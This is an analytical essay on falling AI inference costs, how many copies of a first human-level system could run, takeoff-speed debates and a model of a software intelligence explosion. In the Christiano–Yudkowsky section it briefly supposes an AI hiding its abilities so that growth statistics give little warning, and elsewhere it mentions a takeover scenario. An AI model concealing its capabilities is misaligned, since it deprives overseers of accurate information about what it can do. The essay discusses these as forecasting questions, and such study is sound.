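The estimate describes what the hardware could do if it all ran agents. Some of it will train models or answer ordinary chatbot questions, and delays in building data centres could postpone its use. The estimate also counts hours of work but doesn't measure quality. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. If revenue kept growing at its recent rate of 5× a year, the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, well short of the $2.6 trillion or more that Li and Bye's agent estimate would imply.

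The length of each agent's context could change the number of copies that could run as much as the choice of model does. If each session needs at least 35 tokens a second, as Epoch AI assumed in its estimates for Kimi K2.6, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve about 570 million sessions with 8,000 tokens of input each, but only about 14 million with 128,000 tokens each. A human-level system working on a project for weeks would probably need a long context, although keeping the KV cache between steps would avoid some repeated computation.

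Li and Bye's figures also give a rough ceiling on how many copies of the expensive system could run. A copy that worked at human speed, cost $1,000 an hour and used hardware in proportion to its price would need about as much hardware as 20 Fable 5 agents. Memory shipped through 2027 would allow enough chips to run about 1.5 million to 3 million such copies. That is hundreds of times the 4,600 that $40 billion would buy, so the budget would limit the number of copies long before the chip supply did. After two years of prices falling 13× a year and a growing budget, the 12 million copies in the table would exceed this ceiling unless most of the fall in price came from each copy needing less hardware.

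Part of the fall in price would not increase the number of copies a company could run. Lower profit margins don't free up any chips, and better chips help only a company that can obtain them. A company can run more copies on hardware it already owns only through gains such as smaller models, shorter reasoning and better serving software. Growth in the global chip supply would add to this, since Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a fixed model to grow about 3.4× a year.

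The hardware figures are also a reason to doubt copy counts based on prices. At $50 an hour, 30 million Fable 5 agents running all year would cost about $13 trillion. Three years of AI infrastructure at $1 trillion a year would cost $3 trillion, or about $4 per agent-hour over three years of use, before running costs. Epoch AI puts the yearly operating expenses of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion, against $38 billion to build it, so adding running costs would still leave the total far below $50 an hour.

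A profit margin of 50% would explain only a factor of two. The rest could come from idle chips, computing used for training, or an overestimate of how many agents each chip can run in practice. If the $4 figure is roughly right, the owner of a new system could run several times as many copies for itself as the list price implies. The estimate of 4,600 copies at launch would then be too low, perhaps by a factor of ten.

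### Which input matters most

At launch, the number of copies that could run depends mainly on the hourly cost of each. Doubling the budget would only double the number of copies, but a tenfold error in the hourly cost would make the count wrong by a factor of ten. ARC Prize's estimates for the o3 preview show that an error this large is possible even for a system that already exists.

The rate of decline matters more over time. After six months, a fall of 13× a year gives less than three times as many copies as a fall of 1.7× a year. After two years, it gives about 60 times as many. After about 13 months, the choice between these rates matters more than a tenfold error in the launch price. Growth in spending has a smaller effect. If it continued at 4× a year, it would increase the number of copies at most 16-fold over two years.

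The rate of decline also has the largest effect on the date of wage parity. For a $1,000 launch price, the wait ranges from under a year if prices fall 13× a year to four and a half years if they fall 1.7× a year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether a cheaper model with the same score can do the same work. Researchers could measure this more directly by tracking the cost of completing the same set of jobs to the same standard with each new generation of models.

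## Whether falling costs soften or strengthen the claim

What inference costs do to the starting-high claim depends on which measure a first human-level system is supposed to start high on. It could be any of these:

- ability, or the hardest jobs the system can do at any price
- work per dollar, or how much of a given job a buyer gets for the money
- total work, or everything that all the running copies get done

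Total work is work per dollar multiplied by spending. A forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is based on both AI's ability and the total work it can do. Davidson counts AI as able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks only when it can do them and enough copies can run to replace everyone who does them now.

A first system could be very high on ability and low on the other two. If it cost $1,000 to do an hour of human work, Anthropic's entire computing budget would buy the work of about 19,000 full-time employees, or one for about every 5,000 knowledge workers in the United States.

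### Copying a system that is only slightly better

Some people expect a jump because software is easy to copy. Once developers have built one AGI, they can make many more with little extra effort, so the total amount of intelligence in the world could leap. AI Impacts calls this the "deployment scaling" argument. It replies that almost every product is much easier to copy than to design, yet jumps are rare, usually because many copies of something slightly worse already exist. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good, and people who already have a player are slow to switch.

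AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump that has another cause, but that it is hard to see how copying could create one. It accepts that human-level software released at the time of writing would have spread quickly and caused a discontinuity. But such software would have been far ahead of the trend before anyone copied it.

Falling prices make this reply stronger, because the older system has had time to get cheap. Suppose last year's best system could do 60% of the jobs in an office and cost $1,000 at launch for each hour of human work. If its price fell 13× in a year, it now costs $77. A new system can do 90% of the jobs, but it costs $1,000. The old system is much cheaper for the 60% of jobs that both can do, and a person paid $100 an hour is cheaper for the 30% that only the new system can do. A buyer who only wants the work done therefore has no reason to switch on the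 first day.

The "train vs. test" argument is a more specific version of deployment scaling. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, train a system with that design, and then run it. AI Impacts says people tend to think the search takes much more computing power than the training, and the training much more than the running. If so, a company with enough chips to create the first AGI could immediately run a vast number of copies.

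*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a toy calculation in which the chips that trained a system could run it for 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one trip through the network, which produces one token. The size of the model roughly cancels out of this kind of estimate. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If chips train a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, they could therefore generate about

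3*D* / *T* tokens a second

For a 100-day training run on 15 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3, this comes to about 5 million tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the chips could run about 150,000 copies. The 40 million passes in the presentation would be enough for 1.1 million copies. Both figures are upper limits, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training.

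AI Impacts gives much the same reply as before, that the copies would replace somewhat worse software. But it thinks it is more likely in this case to have failed to understand a stronger form of the argument.

Long outputs weaken the argument further. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord cites Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If developers improve their systems by using 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

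Ord had expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owner could then have deployed them at a profit and used it to buy chips for more copies. A system that costs more than a person would delay this loop, and researchers could study it, or show it to world leaders, before it transformed society. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and a more expensive first system. Both effects depend on developers using the extra computing when customers run the model. If they use it during training, the finished system could still be cheap to run.

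### Whether weaker versions come first

The reply to deployment scaling works only if slightly worse AI already exists when the first AGI arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that it will. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his later debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more sudden change.

Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. He reasons that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing technology would also have large effects. Governments would then see the change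 coming and have time to test weaker systems. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth on the right graph and still have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress hasn't changed. Yudkowsky adds that regulation could keep weaker AI out of the economy, and that an AI might hide its abilities, so growth statistics may give little warning.

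Much of the debate was about chimpanzees. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that intelligence can cross a threshold. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. AI companies do want useful products, so they would make a small change that made a product ten times better. This difference seems a good reason not to rely much on the chimpanzee comparison, though it doesn't show that AI has no threshold.

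Inference costs test Christiano's premise more directly. If a slightly weaker model can get the same result by spending more, a new ability first appears at a very high price and then gets cheaper, so anyone who follows prices can see it coming. OpenAI's o3 preview fits this pattern. It reached its higher ARC-AGI-1 score at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars a puzzle, a year before another model did better for under $12. But if the weaker model fails however much it spends, no amount of money buys the ability until a better model has it. Some paid work may be like this. The best agents still fail most freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, and nobody has shown that spending more would change that.

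### How a steady fall can still bring a sudden change

Yudkowsky compares AGI to the nuclear bomb. A country goes from having no bomb to having one at a specific moment, without first having a slightly worse bomb. On this view, going from no AGI to the first one is the important jump. The first version of an invention usually matters little, because most inventions do only a few things. A machine that could do science and engineering in general would be an exception, even if all its components had improved gradually.

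A high price would not remove that kind of impact. The first nuclear weapons were extremely expensive and scarce, but they still changed how governments behaved. A few thousand copies of a human-level system would do a tiny share of the world's work, but their owner could assign all of them to one valuable problem.

The costly stage could also be short. At the faster measured rates of decline, even a launch price of $10,000 an hour would fall to a professional's wage in under two years. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. In The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Helen Toner*, she argues that society needs this time to build resilience against misuse.

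Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level falls dramatically. A policy aimed at the frontier therefore has to cover a few increasingly expensive projects, while a policy aimed at a fixed ability has to cover more and more people who can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models this with developers of different sizes. The largest investor reaches a given ability first. A smaller developer can reach it later, once efficiency has improved further, but by then the largest investor has moved well beyond it.

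Both of these accounts concern the cost of training. Cheap inference shortens the buffer for outsiders only if they can also train a similar model, download one or buy access. If the owner keeps its system private, falling inference costs benefit only the owner at first.

A price can fall very fast without a discontinuity. If earlier levels of ability also got 13 times cheaper each year, then one year of falling prices is one year of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of zero. But after two years of the same fall, a fixed budget could run 169 times as many copies. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such change to Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted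 by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it would be significantly superhuman within another year.

AI Impacts expects anything important to show up as a jump in some broader and older measure. With a costly first system, that jump could come well after launch. Take the lowest price of an hour of skilled work, whether a person or a machine does it, and suppose that it has been falling 2% a year. While the system costs more than a person, this price does not change. If the system reaches the person's $100 wage and a new model then halves its price, the improvement is worth

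ln(2) / −ln(0.98) ≈ 34 years

of progress at the old rate. An ordinary price cut would therefore be enough to cause a substantial discontinuity. The example supports the group's inference that an important change shows up in broader measures, but it also means that the absence of a jump at launch would be weak evidence that none was coming.

The jump would be less sharp for the economy as a whole. AI Impacts similarly responds to the idea that overtaking humans is a natural threshold by pointing out that people's skills vary widely and that the gap between human and machine differs from task to task. Wages differ too, so a falling price would undercut some occupations many months before others.

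Employers also need time to adopt a cheap system. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, changed how they work and dealt with regulation. These delays are a good reason to expect a gradual effect on most jobs, but they apply much less to an AI company that uses copies of its own system for research. The most sudden effects could therefore come inside AI companies. Grace thought a group could take over the world without a step change in anything, but she considered a takeover more likely after a step change.

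### Many weak copies and one able researcher

Counting copies assumes that enough hours of cheap work can replace better work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption for AI research. Standard growth models add all researchers into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a set of tasks that all need doing.

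Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, *α*. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing on those tasks, so for a fixed stock of chips it determines the amount of AI labour, *X*, measured in human-researcher equivalents. With *L* human researchers, research output is

*R* = [*α*^(1/*σ*) *X*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*α*)^(1/*σ*) *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

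The number *σ* describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, and any value below 1 means tasks that get too little work limit total output. The formula applies while *α* is below *X*/(*L* + *X*). Above that point AI labour is the scarcer input, so people help with the automated tasks too, and output is *L* + *X*.

The formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the people would produce without AI:

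| AI labour per human researcher | 1 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 2× | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks | 2× | 11× | 68× | 366× |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 per person raises output by about a quarter. No number of copies can raise output above 5.9×, because people still have to do the other half.

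This is a problem for the reply to deployment scaling. Cheap copies of a weaker system do not make a better system's arrival gradual if they leave essential tasks undone. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90% multiplies output by about 12 when there are 100 units of AI labour per person, but makes no difference when there is only one. In this model, many cheap predecessors make the jump larger, because the computing that ran them can now do more kinds of work.

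Most of the gain would still be delayed if the better system needed much more computing at launch. If it needed ten times as much for each task, the same chips would supply 10 units of AI labour per person instead of 100, and output would only double, from 5.5× to 11×. If it needed a hundred times as much, using it for everything would give an output of 2×, and the company would do better to keep the old system for the tasks it could already do. As the computing needed for each task fell, output would rise towards 68×.

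### Whether cheaper AI would speed up its own progress

Tadepalli built the model to find out when AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or people. Ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress has to increase research output enough to make the next one possible. Tadepalli shows that capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. Human-only tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

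The condition for each can be written as a return that has to exceed 1:

- efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input
- capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − *σ*) × growth of research input)

Tadepalli estimates the growth of research input from the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has risen by about 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4×. Efficiency has grown by an estimated 0.92 log points a year, so its return to research input is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

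The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines these with data on how long tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still required humans. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more training compute accounts for the rest. Counting only the software share gives a capability return of 3.45.

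To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

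The efficiency estimate is uncertain partly because it combines very different sources. Half the weight goes to the MIT group's figure for algorithmic progress in inference, 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond, and half to three studies of training efficiency, one of which implies almost no progress (0.09 log points a year). The MIT figure alone would give a return of about 1.36, compared with 1.07 for the combined estimate. Correcting the MIT group's hardware adjustment would raise the combined return only to about 1.12. Roodman's 13× a year would give about 3, but using it would be a mistake because it also includes cheaper chips, lower profit margins and savings that developers get by spending more on training.

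If the central estimate is right, cheaper AI researchers would hardly speed up the fall in costs over a year or two. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(*r* − 1), where *r* is the lower of the two returns. At the central estimate of 1.07, each doubling makes progress only about 5% faster, which would be hard to notice because AI prices move so unevenly. The 95% interval for the lower return runs from 0.44, at which each doubling would slow progress by about a third, to 2.21, at which it would make progress 2.3 times as fast.

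The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could slow research however many AI researchers there were. It also treats better-than-human research judgement only as extra efficiency, which could understate its effect. And it assumes that AI never does every research task, whereas an AGI could. As the share of tasks that only humans can do approaches zero, output approaches *L* + *X*, so each extra copy counts as one more researcher. The number of copies, and therefore the running cost, would then matter even more than in the model.

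AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate events, so a forecast of an explosion needs a reason why AI would be different. It also says that quantitative models suggesting very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Tadepalli's model is one, but its central estimate is too close to 1 to settle the question.

A system could make itself cheaper to run by alternating long reasoning with distillation. Forethought gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using its network thousands of times to search ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict the results of that search directly, so that it could do in one pass some of what had previously taken thousands. The next round of search started with this improved network. A human-level system might make its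 reasoning cheaper in the same way, but Go has a clear winner, whereas many research questions have no quick test of whether an answer is right.

A high launch price could delay this feedback. AI Impacts (2014) considered human-level AI that costs about as much as a human, rather than human-level AI at any cost, the relevant concept for thinking about how ordinary AI development could grow into an intelligence explosion. But a company that values top researchers' time at more than $1,000 an hour could start using the system for research well before it was cheap enough for other work.

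### What would favour each side

Analysts could learn most by tracking particular jobs and recording when a system first did each one acceptably, what it cost, and when a system could do it as cheaply as a person. If new abilities usually appeared at very high prices, and cheaper systems could already do most of the same work, that would support Christiano's view and soften the claim. The claim would also be weaker if each generation took longer than the last to become affordable, as Ord fears. Rapid world economic growth before the first AGI would also be evidence for gradual change, but slow growth would not be strong evidence against it, given Yudkowsky's points about regulation.

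Falling costs would strengthen the claim if, within months of a system first doing a job that no earlier system could do at any cost, automating that job became cheaper than human labour. The case would be stronger still if automating a single new task greatly increased the output of a whole project, since that would mean the task had been limiting what cheap, weaker systems could contribute.

The key measure for the feedback on research is how quickly algorithmic improvements reduce the computing needed for a fixed task. With research staff growing 2.4× a year, a reduction clearly faster than 2.4× a year would put the efficiency return above 1 in Tadepalli's model. An explosion would then depend on whether the capability return was also above 1. A clearly slower reduction would mean that cheaper AI researchers could not sustain an acceleration by themselves, however many tasks they learned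 to do.
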